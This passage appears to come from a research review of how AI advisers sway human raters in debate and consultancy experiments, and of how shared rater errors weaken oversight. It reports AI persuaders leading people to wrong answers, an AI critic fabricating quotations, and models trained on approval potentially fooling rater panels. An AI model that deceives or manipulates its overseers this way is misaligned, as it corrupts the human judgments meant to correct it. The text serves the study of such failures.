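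Payment probably doesn't explain the result. The first 67 participants earned a flat fee for each question, and the other 39 also got $15 for each correct answer. Confidence in wrong answers rose in both groups. The bonus was not a proper scoring rule, since a participant who gave the right answer 51% earned as much as one who gave it 99%. But the same payments applied to all three ratings, so a participant who always exaggerated would have inflated the first rating too.

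Recchia and colleagues also gave the questions to ten people who had no AI help. They got 73% right, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, better than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, and two scored only 50% and 58%. With so few people this is only suggestive, but it fits the idea that seeing GPT-4's answers moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers towards GPT-4's own 75%.

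### A lone adviser compared with a debate

GPT-4 gave its own best answer in that experiment. Rahman and colleagues instead assigned GPT-4o a side to argue, which was wrong about half the time. They recruited 68 Americans, half with mainstream views on COVID-19 and half who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks didn't work. Participants judged whether a claim was true, such as that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones, and stated their confidence. They then exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4o and judged the claim again. One copy of GPT-4o argued for its assigned side in the consultancy condition, while two copies argued for opposite sides in the debate condition.

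| | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 61.4% → 60.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
| Brier score | 0.266 → 0.335 | 0.272 → 0.231 |

Under consultancy, accuracy fell only from 61.4% to 60.0%, but the Brier score became much worse, rising by 0.069. For raters who state the same well-calibrated probability on every claim, that drop in accuracy would raise the score by only 0.003, so nearly all of the rise must come from confidence that no longer matched the verdicts. By the same calculation, a little over half of the improvement under debate came from better accuracy, and the rest came from a better match between confidence and verdicts.

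Consultancy also made people more confident in their existing mistakes. Participants with mainstream views who were wrong both before and after the conversation became about 20 points more confident under consultancy and 10 under debate. After both kinds of conversation, people were most overconfident when they said they were more than 80% sure.

These Brier scores are flawed because some participants said they were less than 40% confident in their own true-or-false verdict. Anyone who thought so should have given the opposite verdict, so these participants were probably using the scale to express how strongly they felt. This may be one reason why even the starting scores were worse than 0.25, the score anyone can get by always saying 50%. This use of the scale affects the scores both before and after the conversation, so it is less of a problem for the change between them.

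The comparison between consultancy and debate has a more serious weakness. All 68 participants did the consultancies first, and Rahman and colleagues then chose 51 of them for the debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and probably more careful. They started with almost the same accuracy and Brier score as the consultancy judges, but they may still have been better at learning from an argument. This weakens the finding that debate is better, but not the finding that consultancy made calibration worse, which doesn't depend on the comparison.

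#### How often the adviser is right

The damage also depended on how often the consultant was wrong. The published session counts show that participants' accuracy rose from 62% to 84% when the consultant argued for the truth and fell from 61% to 37% when it argued for the wrong side. Since both happened about equally often, the gains and losses cancelled out. If participants had responded the same way to a consultant that was right 75% of the time, their accuracy would have risen to about 72%, and much of their added confidence would have been justified.

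A smaller experiment by Recchia and colleagues supports this. They had 192 people question a chatbot that was right 75% of the time, and first showed half of them arguments for both possible answers. This group was at least as accurate as the other (73% right compared with 69%), but its Brier score was worse (0.376 compared with 0.329). According to Recchia and colleagues, the people who hadn't seen both arguments trusted the chatbot more, and it was usually right. Hearing both sides seems to make people less willing to rely on a single adviser, which improves calibration when the adviser is right only half the time but can worsen it when the adviser is usually right.

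#### Earlier results with human speakers

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* reported a similar advantage for debate in 2023, using mostly student debaters from New York University as speakers and judges. Because the judges hadn't read the stories, their opening probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. Almost all of their final confidence must therefore have come from what the speakers told them.

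| Speakers | Sessions | ECE of final verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Two people debating | 154 | 0.11 |
| One person as consultant | 96 | 0.17 |
| Two copies of GPT-4 debating | 87 | 0.16 |
| GPT-4 as consultant | 76 | 0.17 |

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* found that judges were better calibrated after human debates than after human consultancies, but that the format made almost no difference to their calibration when GPT-4 was arguing. The paper suggests that GPT-4 was still too poor a debater and liar for the format to matter.

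Differences in sample size slightly exaggerate the gaps. ECE counts every deviation as positive, so chance deviations add up instead of cancelling out. With verdicts spread evenly over five bins, perfectly calibrated judges would have an average ECE of about 0.06 in 154 sessions and 0.08 in 76. Sample size therefore explains only a small part of the difference between 0.11 and 0.17.

When judges were less than 90% confident, they were too cautious after human debates and too confident after human consultancies. Above 90%, they were overconfident in every setting. In human debates, judges who were at least 95% confident were right only 88% of the time. This overconfidence matters because developers are most likely to accept a verdict without checking it when the rater sounds certain.

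An average can also hide large differences between people. Khan and colleagues found that their 21 human judges' Brier scores varied more under consultancy than under debate. The variation came from sessions in which the consultant argued for a wrong answer, so some judges resisted misleading consultants far better than others. Judges were also slightly more confident after debates, but they were more accurate too, so the extra confidence was at least partly justified.

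### Drift without manipulation, and manipulation without drift

The experiments by Recchia and colleagues show that people can become more confident in wrong answers even when nobody has told the model to argue for them. GPT-4, like most chatbots, had been trained on human ratings, which may have made its mistakes more convincing. But the experiments didn't include a version without this training for comparison, and the participants' habits may explain the whole effect. The questions were also unusually hard for laypeople to research, so experts might do better.

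A change in question difficulty can also look like drift, because people often fail to lower their confidence enough when questions get harder. Suppose raters report 80% confidence on every question, and get 85% of easy questions and 65% of hard ones right. If a study uses the easy questions to test the old version of a model and the hard ones to test the new version, the raters will go from 5 points underconfident to 15 points overconfident, even if both versions argue the same way. Asking about the same questions each time, as in the experiment by Recchia and colleagues, removes this problem from the comparison over time. It doesn't remove the problem from the comparison between GPT-4's right and wrong answers, since the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong may also have been the ones on which a web search was most likely to mislead people.

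Confidence in wrong answers is a poor test of calibration. A rater who gave every one of GPT-4's answers a 75% chance of being right would have been perfectly calibrated over the 48 questions, but would still have accepted all 12 wrong answers, because they would know how often the AI was wrong but not on which questions. Compared with that 75%, the estimated 78% confidence in wrong answers looks only slightly high, and more of the excess is in the 88% confidence in right answers.

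An AI can mislead people while leaving their calibration perfect. Suppose raters are 80% confident and 80% accurate, and an AI adviser confuses them until they are 55% confident and 55% accurate. Their ECE is zero before and after, and their drift is zero, although they now get 45% of the answers wrong. Their Brier score would get worse, rising from 0.16 to about 0.25. Researchers looking for manipulation therefore need to measure accuracy and the Brier score as well as drift.

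#### Adding an honest but fallible adviser

To find out how much of a drift comes from the AI's persuasion, a study could randomly assign raters to two advisers. One would be honest but fallible, giving its best answer and its real reasons. The other would be the system under test, for example a model trained on approval. Both should be right equally often and make their mistakes on the same questions, and raters should hear the same thing about how reliable their adviser is. Then

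excess drift = drift with the tested adviser − drift with the honest adviser

Confirmation bias, ordinary deference and hard questions should affect raters with the honest adviser and raters with the tested one about equally, so they largely cancel out when the two groups are compared. If confidence rose by 12 points and accuracy by 8 with the honest adviser, the drift would be 4 points. If confidence rose by 20 points and accuracy by 3 with the tested adviser, the drift would be 17 points, and the 13-point difference would be due to how the tested adviser argued. A third group with no adviser would show how much confidence rises from research alone.

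None of these experiments compared an honest adviser with one that was trying to persuade. Rahman and colleagues, like the 2023 debate study, used only advisers that argued for whichever side they were given. Recchia and colleagues had an adviser that gave its own answers, but none that was trying to persuade. The comparison would also help developers choose a remedy. If both advisers caused the same drift, retraining the model to be less persuasive would achieve little. Changing how raters work would make more sense, for instance by hiding the AI's answer until they have done their own research.

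## Does agreement among raters show that they are right?

Agreement is good evidence that raters are right only if they are unlikely to make the same mistakes. An argument that misleads one rater may mislead the others in the same way, and then they will all agree on a wrong answer. How raters came to agree, and whether their judgments survive objections, can be more informative than the agreement itself.

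### What different tests of agreement can reveal

In the simplest test, several people rate the same output without seeing each other's verdicts. If they agree, the verdict probably isn't one person's mistake. But agreement can't rule out manipulation, because anything that misleads most people also produces agreement. Researchers with an answer key can look for a more specific sign of manipulation by checking whether raters agree on wrong answers more often after a model's training than before it.

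A convergence test checks whether people with opposite beliefs reach the same answer after hearing from an AI. Their earlier beliefs can't explain the shared answer, so the AI probably changed at least one side's mind. If it changed the minds of people who had been right, it misled them.

A challenge test checks whether raters keep their judgment after hearing an objection. A rater who never changes their judgment may be well informed or just stubborn, and one who does change it may be correcting a mistake or making one. So the useful figure is how much more often raters keep right judgments than wrong ones.

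### How shared mistakes defeat a majority vote

Suppose five raters are each right about 70% of outputs, and their mistakes are independent, so one rater's mistake makes another's no more likely. The majority is right when at least three of them are:

P(majority right) = 10(0.7)³(0.3)² + 5(0.7)⁴(0.3) + (0.7)⁵ ≈ 0.84

If one misleading argument instead fools all five raters on the same 30% of outputs, they always agree, but the majority is right only 70% of the time. Someone judging by agreement would trust this panel more than the one whose raters make independent errors.

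Real panels probably fall somewhere in between. In each row of this invented example, every rater is right 70% of the time:

| How the five raters go wrong | Majority is right | Unanimous verdicts are right |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 84% | 99% |
| All fooled on the same 20% of outputs, independent on the rest | 79% | 67% |
| All fooled on the same 30% of outputs | 70% | 70% |
| A changing group of three fooled on half the outputs | 50% | 100% |

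When a misleading argument fools every rater on 20% of outputs, a third of the unanimous verdicts are wrong, but the majority is right in about 97% of split votes. In this case, disagreement is a better sign that the majority is right, because it shows that the argument hasn't fooled the whole panel. Adding raters cannot raise the majority's accuracy above 80%.

In the last row, the majority is less accurate than any one of its members. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a paper on panels of AI judges, cites a 1996 result by Austen-Smith and Banks that a group of voters with correlated errors can do worse than an individual. This matters for training because a model rewarded for winning a majority of five raters has to fool only three of them.

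Statisticians express the cost of shared errors as an effective number of raters:

effective raters = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of raters and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. With nine raters and a correlation of 0.44, the effective number of votes is about two. This number stays below 1 ÷ ρ no matter how many raters are added.

Raters can share errors even if nobody is trying to deceive them. In the programming pilot by Wen and colleagues, raters' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the full set of tests (0.49). If their errors had been independent, and the tests gave a simple pass or fail, the correlation between two raters would have been about 0.24 (0.49 × 0.49). The raters probably missed many of the same bugs because they relied on easy tests.

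### Estimating error rates without an answer key

Votes alone are enough to estimate how often raters are wrong, provided that their errors are independent. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed a method for this in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. They had patient records in mind, where the true value of what observers recorded may be unknown.

A simple case shows why this can work. If two raters are each right with probability a, and their errors are independent, they agree whenever both are right or both are wrong:

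agreement rate = a² + (1 − a)²

If they agree on 82% of outputs, a must be 90% or 10%. Assuming that raters do better than chance settles which.

The full method estimates separate error rates for each rater on correct and incorrect outputs. It starts from provisional answers, such as the majority's, and counts how often each rater departs from them. It then uses these error rates to recalculate the probability that each output is correct:

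P(correct, given the votes) ∝ p × P(vote 1 | correct) × P(vote 2 | correct) × …

where p is the share of all outputs that are correct. The same calculation for "incorrect" gives the other side of the comparison. The two steps repeat until the estimates settle, and raters with low estimated error rates end up counting for more.

The multiplication is valid only if the raters' errors are independent given whether the output is correct. Suppose half the outputs are correct, and each of three raters accepts 80% of correct outputs and 30% of incorrect ones. If all three accept an output, the method gives it a 0.8³ ÷ (0.8³ + 0.3³) = 95% chance of being correct. But if the three always vote alike, their votes provide no more information than one vote, and the true chance is 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.3) = 73%.

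A shared deception can make the method penalise the best rater. Suppose a misleading argument fools four raters on the same 30% of outputs, while a fifth is never fooled. The explanation that best fits the votes is that the four are always right and the fifth is wrong 30% of the time, when the reverse is true. The assumption that raters do better than chance can also fail, as it did with the task-specific reward in the reading experiment by Wen and colleagues. If several such raters had judged each question, the method would probably have mistaken many wrong answers for right ones.

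Knowing each rater's true error rates isn't enough when raters tend to make the same mistakes. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives an example with three AI judges, two of which tend to err together because they share training data and prompts. Even with the correct error rates for each judge, a calculation that treats their errors as independent gives the opposite label from one that accounts for the overlap. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) points out that such overlap is likely because AI judges often share training data and belong to the same model families.

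Newer methods estimate the correlations too, and one of them reduced errors in the combined verdicts by up to 25%, according to *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*. But these methods need the raters' votes to differ on some outputs. If an argument fools every rater on the same outputs, their votes look the same as a perfect panel's, and only outside information can reveal the mistake.

### When raters see one another's answers

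People can also come to agree by copying each other. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect*, Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues (2011) asked 144 students in Zurich to estimate quantities such as the number of murders in Switzerland in 2006. The students sat in separate cubicles, in groups of 12, and gave five estimates for each question. Between estimates, they saw the group's average, everyone's individual estimates or nothing, depending on the question. They earned money only for being close to the truth, so they had no reason to conform for its own sake.

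When students saw others' estimates, their own moved closer together, but the group's estimate did not become significantly more accurate. The truth also ended up nearer the edge of the group's range, so an outsider who relied on that range would have been more easily misled. Yet the students' confidence rose more than when they answered alone.

The result needs careful reading, because of an identity that Lorenz and colleagues use:

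error of the group's average = average individual error − diversity

All three terms are squared distances. Suppose two people guess 60 and 100, and the truth is 100. Their average guess of 80 has an error of 400, and their individual errors average 800. If both then move to 80, the error of the average is still 400, but the average individual error halves to 400. A researcher who scored each rater separately would therefore see improvement, even though the group's average was no closer to the truth.

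Social influence doesn't always work this way. Almaatouq, Rahimian and colleagues (2022), in *The distribution of initial estimates moderates the effect of social influence*, reanalysed four experiments in which 2,885 people made numerical estimates. Groups were more likely to improve after interacting if a few members had started with very high guesses, which distort a simple average. If the first guesses were more evenly spread, unequal influence tended to make the group less accurate. Panels of raters who choose between "correct" and "incorrect" may not get the same benefit, because their verdicts have no extreme values to correct.

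People may grow more confident in their judgment of an item without discussing it. In *Diversity of opinions promotes herding in uncertain crowds*, people estimated the prices of paintings, discussed some of the paintings in groups and then estimated again. Their estimates moved closer together mainly for the paintings they had discussed, but their confidence rose by about the same amount whether or not they had discussed the painting.

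No one was trying to deceive the participants in these experiments, so convergence on a wrong answer isn't enough to show that an AI manipulated anyone. Researchers can rule out influence between raters by collecting every verdict before raters see each other's.

### Raters who began with opposite beliefs

Carro and colleagues ran a convergence test with 507 people. About half began with a true belief about a scientific or technological topic, and half with a false one, such as that nobody had ever built a reliable supersonic aircraft. Participants then chose between two more specific statements, for example that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or that it only paid for research into them. They chose again after either a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or a conversation with one copy arguing for a single statement.

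Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% (p = 0.028), while accuracy under consultancy stayed close to 50%. The number of people who changed their minds in each direction shows where the difference came from:

| | Debate (92 people) | Consultancy (80 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed from wrong to right | 19 of 54 (35%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Changed from right to wrong | 4 of 38 (11%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

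Debate did better than consultancy at keeping people right who were already right, but no better at correcting people who started out wrong. The lone consultant argued for each statement about equally often and changed people's minds at nearly the same rate whether they had been right or wrong. If debate and consultancy are treated as challenge tests, right judgments survived debate much more often than wrong ones, but survived consultancy slightly less often.

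Debate also narrowed the gap in accuracy between the two groups from 42 points to 26, while under consultancy it stayed at about 23. Accuracy on the specific question rose from 20% to 44% among people whose general belief was false, and from 62% to 70% among those whose general belief was true. If participants had just become unsure and started guessing, the group that began at 62% would have become less accurate. However, neither group's change was statistically significant on its own.

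The result is less certain than it first appears. The debate group's initial accuracy was unusually low, so it had more room to improve. Its final accuracy of 57.6% is only about 1.5 standard errors above guessing and about 1.2 above the consultancy group's final accuracy. The gain under debate exceeded the change under consultancy by about 2.1 standard errors. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves from sources they considered reliable, without having experts check them. They recruited about 690 people and kept 507, mainly excluding those who failed an attention check or finished too quickly.

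#### Voting and discussion

To test voting, Carro and colleagues put 216 of the participants into 72 groups of three after the experiment. The members of each group had read the same debate and given their verdicts before any discussion. A simple majority vote was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by reported confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains were statistically significant.

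These figures compare the groups before and after debate, so most of the gain comes from debate rather than voting. Individuals who had read a debate gave the right answer about 61% of the time, and voting added only a few points. Weighting by confidence gave the right answer in just two more groups than a simple majority did. The 72 groups are also too few to show whether the voters' mistakes were independent.

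Discussion did not improve accuracy. In another condition, small groups talked for 3 to 10 minutes after reading a debate. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100, much as it had for the students in Zurich. About as many people gave up a right answer during discussion (5.5%) as a wrong one (4.7%).

#### Panels of AI judges

Carro and colleagues, by contrast, found that when AI judges discussed their verdicts, those in the minority gave up right answers more often than wrong ones. They told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold either a true or a false general belief, then had them read a debate and confer. In panels of three, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 25.8% of the time and a wrong one 17.7% of the time. In panels of seven, the figures were 16.5% and 8.6%. Making three-judge panels reach a consensus lowered accuracy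 from 49.0% to 44.0%.

The imbalance reversed in panels that mixed different models. With seven judges, those in the minority gave up a right answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The difference between mixed and uniform panels was statistically clear only with seven judges. Judges in the mixed panels also had different demographic personas, so the variety of models may not have caused the reversal. Some judges may also have kept their false beliefs because those beliefs came from their instructions.

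### More accurate raters who caught fewer errors

If raters' errors become more like the AI's, their agreement with it is weaker evidence that they are right, even if they become more accurate overall. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) found this pattern in 35,613 judgments by 416 raters. The 3,957 questions covered tasks such as checking facts, spotting deception and judging whether an AI agent's plan was safe. Three people answered each question, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

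Without help, these groups were right on 62.5% of questions, and the model Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%. On 12.7% of all questions, the people were right and Sonnet was wrong, so someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78.0%. Both were wrong on the remaining 22%. If their errors had been independent, both would have been wrong on only about 13%, so people and the model already shared many mistakes. Errors were even more strongly correlated between Sonnet and Google's Gemini (0.60) than between people and a model (0.41).

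Shi and colleagues tested two kinds of assistance. In one, Sonnet listed up to three possible answers in random order, with reasons. In the other, Gemini split the task into parts, filled in the ones it was confident about and left the rest to the rater.

| | No assistance | Three answers from Sonnet | Task split up by Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on all questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
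| Accuracy where Sonnet was wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Accuracy where Gemini was wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

With Gemini's help, raters were right more often overall because they did better on questions that Gemini got right. But the share of all questions on which both the raters and Gemini were wrong rose from about 23% to about 29%. Measuring only average accuracy would have shown an improvement, even though the raters had become worse at catching Gemini's errors, which is the part of the job that oversight depends on.

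The assistance often left people little to do. On a set of questions about different cultures, Gemini had already filled in 96% of the parts. When Sonnet's top answer was wrong but one of its alternatives was right, raters seldom chose the right one. On a set of questions about deception, they did so only 11% of the time, even though they couldn't see which answer was Sonnet's top one.

These comparisons are observational, so the assistance may not have caused the whole change. The models were also not told to mislead anyone, and people's deference to them could explain much of the result. Shi and colleagues suggest asking for people's judgment before showing them any advice, or giving them evidence without the model's verdict. They also tried to choose automatically between the human and AI answers, using measures such as stated confidence. On average, this did no better than relying on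 whichever source was more accurate overall, so they could tell from a disagreement that someone was wrong, but could not reliably tell who.

### Judgments that collapse when challenged

A judgment can be repeatable and still change when someone argues against it. In *Stability vs. Manipulability*, Dutta and Moharir (2026) had two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, choose the better of two answers to each of 100 prompts. None of the 200 decisions changed when the researchers neutrally asked the judges to reconsider, but 49% changed when the researchers argued for the rejected answer. The most effective challenge was claiming that experts disagreed, which changed 74% of decisions.

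Where human preferences were available, 64% of the changes moved away from them, mainly because about two thirds of the decisions had matched them to begin with. The judges abandoned 45% of the matching decisions and 54% of the others, so they were slightly more willing to give up a decision that people disagreed with. Human preferences are also not ground truth, so a change away from them did not necessarily make a judgment worse.

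When the challenger always argues against the judge's decision, it is impossible to tell whether the challenges steer the judge or the judge's decisions are generally unstable. In a second version, Dutta and Moharir chose which answer to argue for regardless of the judge's decision. Only 19.4% of decisions changed, and they did not shift overall towards the answer that the challenge favoured. So the challenges led judges to change some decisions but did not give the challenger reliable control over which answer they chose.

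### Planning for mistakes that nobody can locate

In a post for the UK government's AI Security Institute, Geoffrey Irving, who co-wrote the original debate proposal, suggests a way to deal with mistakes that raters share. He assumes that people are wrong on at most a small fraction ε of questions, but that nobody knows which ones. He then asks whether a conclusion would hold no matter which questions they got wrong.

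In his version of debate, Alice argues that a statement is true, and Bob tries to refute her. The debate sometimes depends on a human's answer to a smaller question. Bob can replace the human answers to any set of questions with whatever he likes, as long as the set makes up no more than a fraction ε of all questions. If both debaters play ideally, Alice can win exactly when she has an argument that survives any errors of that size.

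Suppose there are 1,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, so Bob can replace ten answers. If Alice's case depends on one human answer, Bob replaces it and wins. If it depends on the majority of 21 answers that all support her, he still loses after replacing ten. Unlike a vote among raters, letting Bob replace answers gives Alice a reason to base her case on many different questions, so that one shared human mistake can't decide it.

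If "1% of questions" means 1% of the questions people normally face, trained debaters might learn to steer every debate towards the strange questions that people get wrong. Measuring errors on the questions that come up in debates would avoid this, but people might be wrong about far more than 1% of those. Bob also can't write down a list covering every possible question. Irving therefore proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, before the debate and asking it whether to reject each human answer as it comes up. Testing Cliff on a random sample of questions would show whether it rejects too many answers. But Cliff would have to work out a great deal in advance.

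A reader of the post objected that Bob might need to replace very few human answers to defeat a true claim. If all the answers that bear on the claim make up less than ε of the total, he can replace them all. Another objection was that nobody can measure ε for questions without known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could sometimes provide better answers for comparison. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the system stopped making useful progress and then lower it slightly. But that would set ε by what the system can tolerate, which may have little to do with how often people are wrong.

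## Can persuasion toward truth be told from persuasion toward error?

Researchers can tell persuasion toward truth from persuasion toward error by randomly assigning which side an AI argues for and measuring its effect on people's answers in each case. In these experiments, a single AI speaker often moves people about as far toward wrong answers as toward right ones. But random assignment doesn't show whether the AI persuaded people fairly, because an AI can use misleading arguments for a true conclusion or honest arguments for a false one.

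If a chatbot raises a rater's confidence in an answer from 50% to 80%, the 30-point change looks the same whether the rater was informed or misled. An answer key shows which happened on that question. But a chatbot that happens to be right on most of a study's questions will look like a good influence, even if its arguments are just as effective when it is wrong.

### Assigning the AI a side at random

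Many studies test persuasion only toward truth or only toward error. In *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (2026), a chatbot argued against conspiracy theories about the killing of Charlie Kirk and the first attempt to assassinate Donald Trump. Belief fell by about 7 points on a 100-point scale compared with a control group that discussed an unrelated topic. The chatbot can therefore correct people, but the study did not test whether it could have misled them just as easily.

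The remedy is to assign the AI at random to argue for the true or the false answer, and to compare both groups with people who answer alone. The overall effect is then

change in accuracy = p × g − (1 − p) × h

Here p is the share of cases in which the AI argues for the truth, g is the gain in accuracy in those cases, and h is the loss in the others.

Suppose g is 10 points and h is 20. If the AI argues for the truth 90% of the time, accuracy rises by 9 − 2 = 7 points. If it does so only half the time, accuracy falls by 10 − 5 = 5 points. The AI improves accuracy overall only when p exceeds h ÷ (g + h), which is 67% here. A developer who tested it only on questions where it was usually right would find it helpful and miss a serious weakness, which would appear once users asked harder questions or someone told the AI to mislead them.

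The formula is exact for the cases a study measured, but g and h may change with p. People who learn that an adviser is usually right will probably trust it more, which makes its good advice more useful and its bad advice more harmful. Experiments often set p at 50% and tell participants that the adviser may be wrong, so their results may underestimate both g and h for an assistant that people trust.

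Assigned arguments also differ from an AI's own mistakes. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that persuaders conceded much more often when they had to defend a false position, and that they usually failed to persuade when they conceded. An AI that is honestly mistaken has no reason to concede, so its errors might convince more people than the errors it defends on instruction. Assigning sides measures how an AI's arguments can affect people, but researchers have to let it choose its own answers to find out how often it argues for the wrong side in practice.

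### Persuasiveness helped judges in debate and hurt them in consultancy

Khan and colleagues ran the first systematic test of how greater persuasiveness affects each side. The questions were about science-fiction stories that the speakers, but not the judges, could read. Each question had a right answer and a tempting wrong one. Debates and consultancies lasted three rounds, and the consultant's assigned answer was wrong half the time. Debaters had up to 150 words per turn and consultants had up to 300, so judges read about the same amount in both formats.

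To make the speakers more persuasive, the researchers had a model write several versions of each argument, often 16. A second model, which hadn't read the story, chose the version most likely to persuade a judge. The selection used no answer key, so it resembles training on approval, although it didn't change the speakers themselves.

Twenty debaters built from four models then played a tournament with GPT-4-Turbo as the judge. Khan and colleagues rated them on the Elo scale, which is best known from chess, and gave each debater separate ratings for defending right and wrong answers. If a debater's rating is L points higher on the right side, and it faces a copy of itself, then

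P(judge picks the right answer) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−L/400))

Debaters generally did better when they defended the right answer, and this lead was larger for the more persuasive ones. A lead of zero means the judge is right half the time, and a lead of 200 points means the judge is right 76% of the time. When copies of the same model debated a separate set of questions, judges were also more accurate if the model was more persuasive.

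In consultancy, selecting more persuasive arguments had the opposite effect. It helped consultants with wrong answers more than those with right ones, and the judge's accuracy fell. Khan and colleagues suggest that RLHF had already made the models good at defending correct answers but poor at defending wrong ones, so they had more room to improve at the latter.

Part of the fall in accuracy follows from how often consultants are assigned the wrong answer. If a consultant always convinces the judge and argues for the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right half the time. Accuracy must therefore approach 50% as consultants get closer to always convincing the judge. If the same consultant argued for the truth 90% of the time, the judge would be right 90% of the time. In debate, only one speaker can win, so accuracy doesn't have to approach 50% as the speakers improve.

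#### What the human judges add

Khan and colleagues also had 21 people make 953 judgments on 47 questions, using the most persuasive speakers.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

People did better with debate whether they asked the speakers questions (p = 0.048) or only read a finished exchange (p = 0.001). When they chose wrongly after a consultancy, it was usually because they had failed to get the key evidence out of a consultant who was defending the wrong answer. Wrong choices after a debate usually happened because the debater with the right answer had chosen poor quotations.

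The human results support the advantage of debate much more strongly than the claim that persuasiveness helps. To test that claim with people, the researchers ran a smaller experiment with two less persuasive debaters, built from Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5. Judges were less accurate than with the GPT-4-Turbo debaters, as expected, but they also answered different questions, and the weaker models may have understood the stories less well. The two weaker debaters produced very similar results, although the AI judges had rated them 139 points apart, a larger gap than the one between the better of the two and GPT-4-Turbo. What persuades an AI judge may therefore be a poor guide to what persuades people.

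#### Quotations that the speakers couldn't fake

The tool that marked genuine quotations for the judges gave the right side an advantage. A speaker with the right answer could usually find a supporting passage, while any quotation invented by a speaker with the wrong answer would go unmarked. When Khan and colleagues showed an AI judge only the arguments, without the quotations, it became less accurate in both formats. It became much more accurate when they showed it only the quotations. In a survey, 81% of the human judges who replied said they had relied mostly on quotations.

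Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the tool, a speaker could make up a different story in which the wrong answer was right. They also chose questions that careful readers had all answered correctly and found unambiguous. Their result is good evidence that persuasion leads toward truth when the evidence is clear and speakers can't forge it. Many real disputes have weaker safeguards. Even with an opponent present, a speaker may cite a source that nobody has time to look up. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge, its critic made up quotations.

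### AI compared with paid human persuaders

A single AI adviser can be better than a person at persuading people toward both right and wrong answers. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), 888 people took a quiz of ten two-option questions, including trivia, misleading "illusion" questions and forecasts. Some took it alone. The rest chatted about each question with either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or another person, who tried to persuade them to choose an answer randomly assigned to be right or wrong. Quiz takers earned money for correct answers, and human persuaders earned money when quiz takers chose the assigned answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a person or an AI and might not be helpful. A follow-up study tested DeepSeek v3 and replaced the forecasts with questions on finance and conspiracy theories.

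| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argues for the right answer | Persuader argues for the wrong answer | Share of truthful arguments needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) | 50% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) | 55% |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) | 68% |

If each persuader argued for the truth 90% of the time, quiz takers would gain about 9 points from Claude and about 6 from either DeepSeek or the paid people. At 50%, they would gain nothing from the paid people, lose about 1 point with Claude and almost 5 with DeepSeek. Someone who looked only at the 90% figures would think DeepSeek and the paid people were about equally good advisers.

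#### Why a bigger loss doesn't make falsehood more convincing

People who took the quiz alone got 75% of the questions right, so truthful arguments could raise accuracy by at most 25 points, while false ones could lower it by up to 75. DeepSeek's truthful arguments raised accuracy by 8.3 points, about a third of the possible gain, and its false arguments lowered it by 17.5 points, about a quarter of the possible loss. The larger loss therefore doesn't show that its false arguments were twice as persuasive as its true ones.

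Signal detection can tell persuasion toward truth from persuasion toward error if choosing the persuader's answer counts as accepting it. Quiz takers accepted Claude's answer 82.4% of the time when it was right and 44.9% of the time when it was wrong. Without persuasion, they would have chosen those same answers 70.2% and 29.8% of the time. Sensitivity (d′) is about 1.06 with or without persuasion, but persuasion lowers the threshold for accepting an answer (c) from 0 to −0.40. So Claude made people more willing to accept whatever it argued for, but no worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

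The paid human persuaders also left sensitivity almost unchanged, at about 1.09. With DeepSeek it fell from about 1.4 to 1.2, a difference that could be due to chance. These estimates are rough because they pool people and questions of varying difficulty, but they suggest that all three persuaders worked mainly by making people more ready to agree.

#### People became warier of the AI

Quiz takers followed Claude's advice less often as the quiz went on. Its advantage over human persuaders started at about 13 points and shrank by about 1 point per question. The decline came from questions on which Claude argued for the wrong answer, while its truthful arguments lost little or none of their effect. DeepSeek showed the same pattern.

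Liu and colleagues also looked at quiz takers who had stayed at least 80% confident in a right answer while Claude argued against it. They followed Claude 72.6% of the time beforehand and 60.5% afterwards. Those who had the same experience with a human persuader hardly changed. People may therefore learn to discount an AI after they catch it being wrong, which would limit the damage from an AI that often misleads them. This protection would be weaker with an AI that is wrong only on questions people can't check, because they would rarely catch the errors.

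Claude's messages were about five times as long as the human persuaders' (70 words per question compared with 14) and used more words like "completely" and "totally". These words statistically accounted for a small part of Claude's advantage, but the researchers didn't vary the wording at random, so they may only be a marker of something else in the messages.

### One model arguing for and against conspiracy theories

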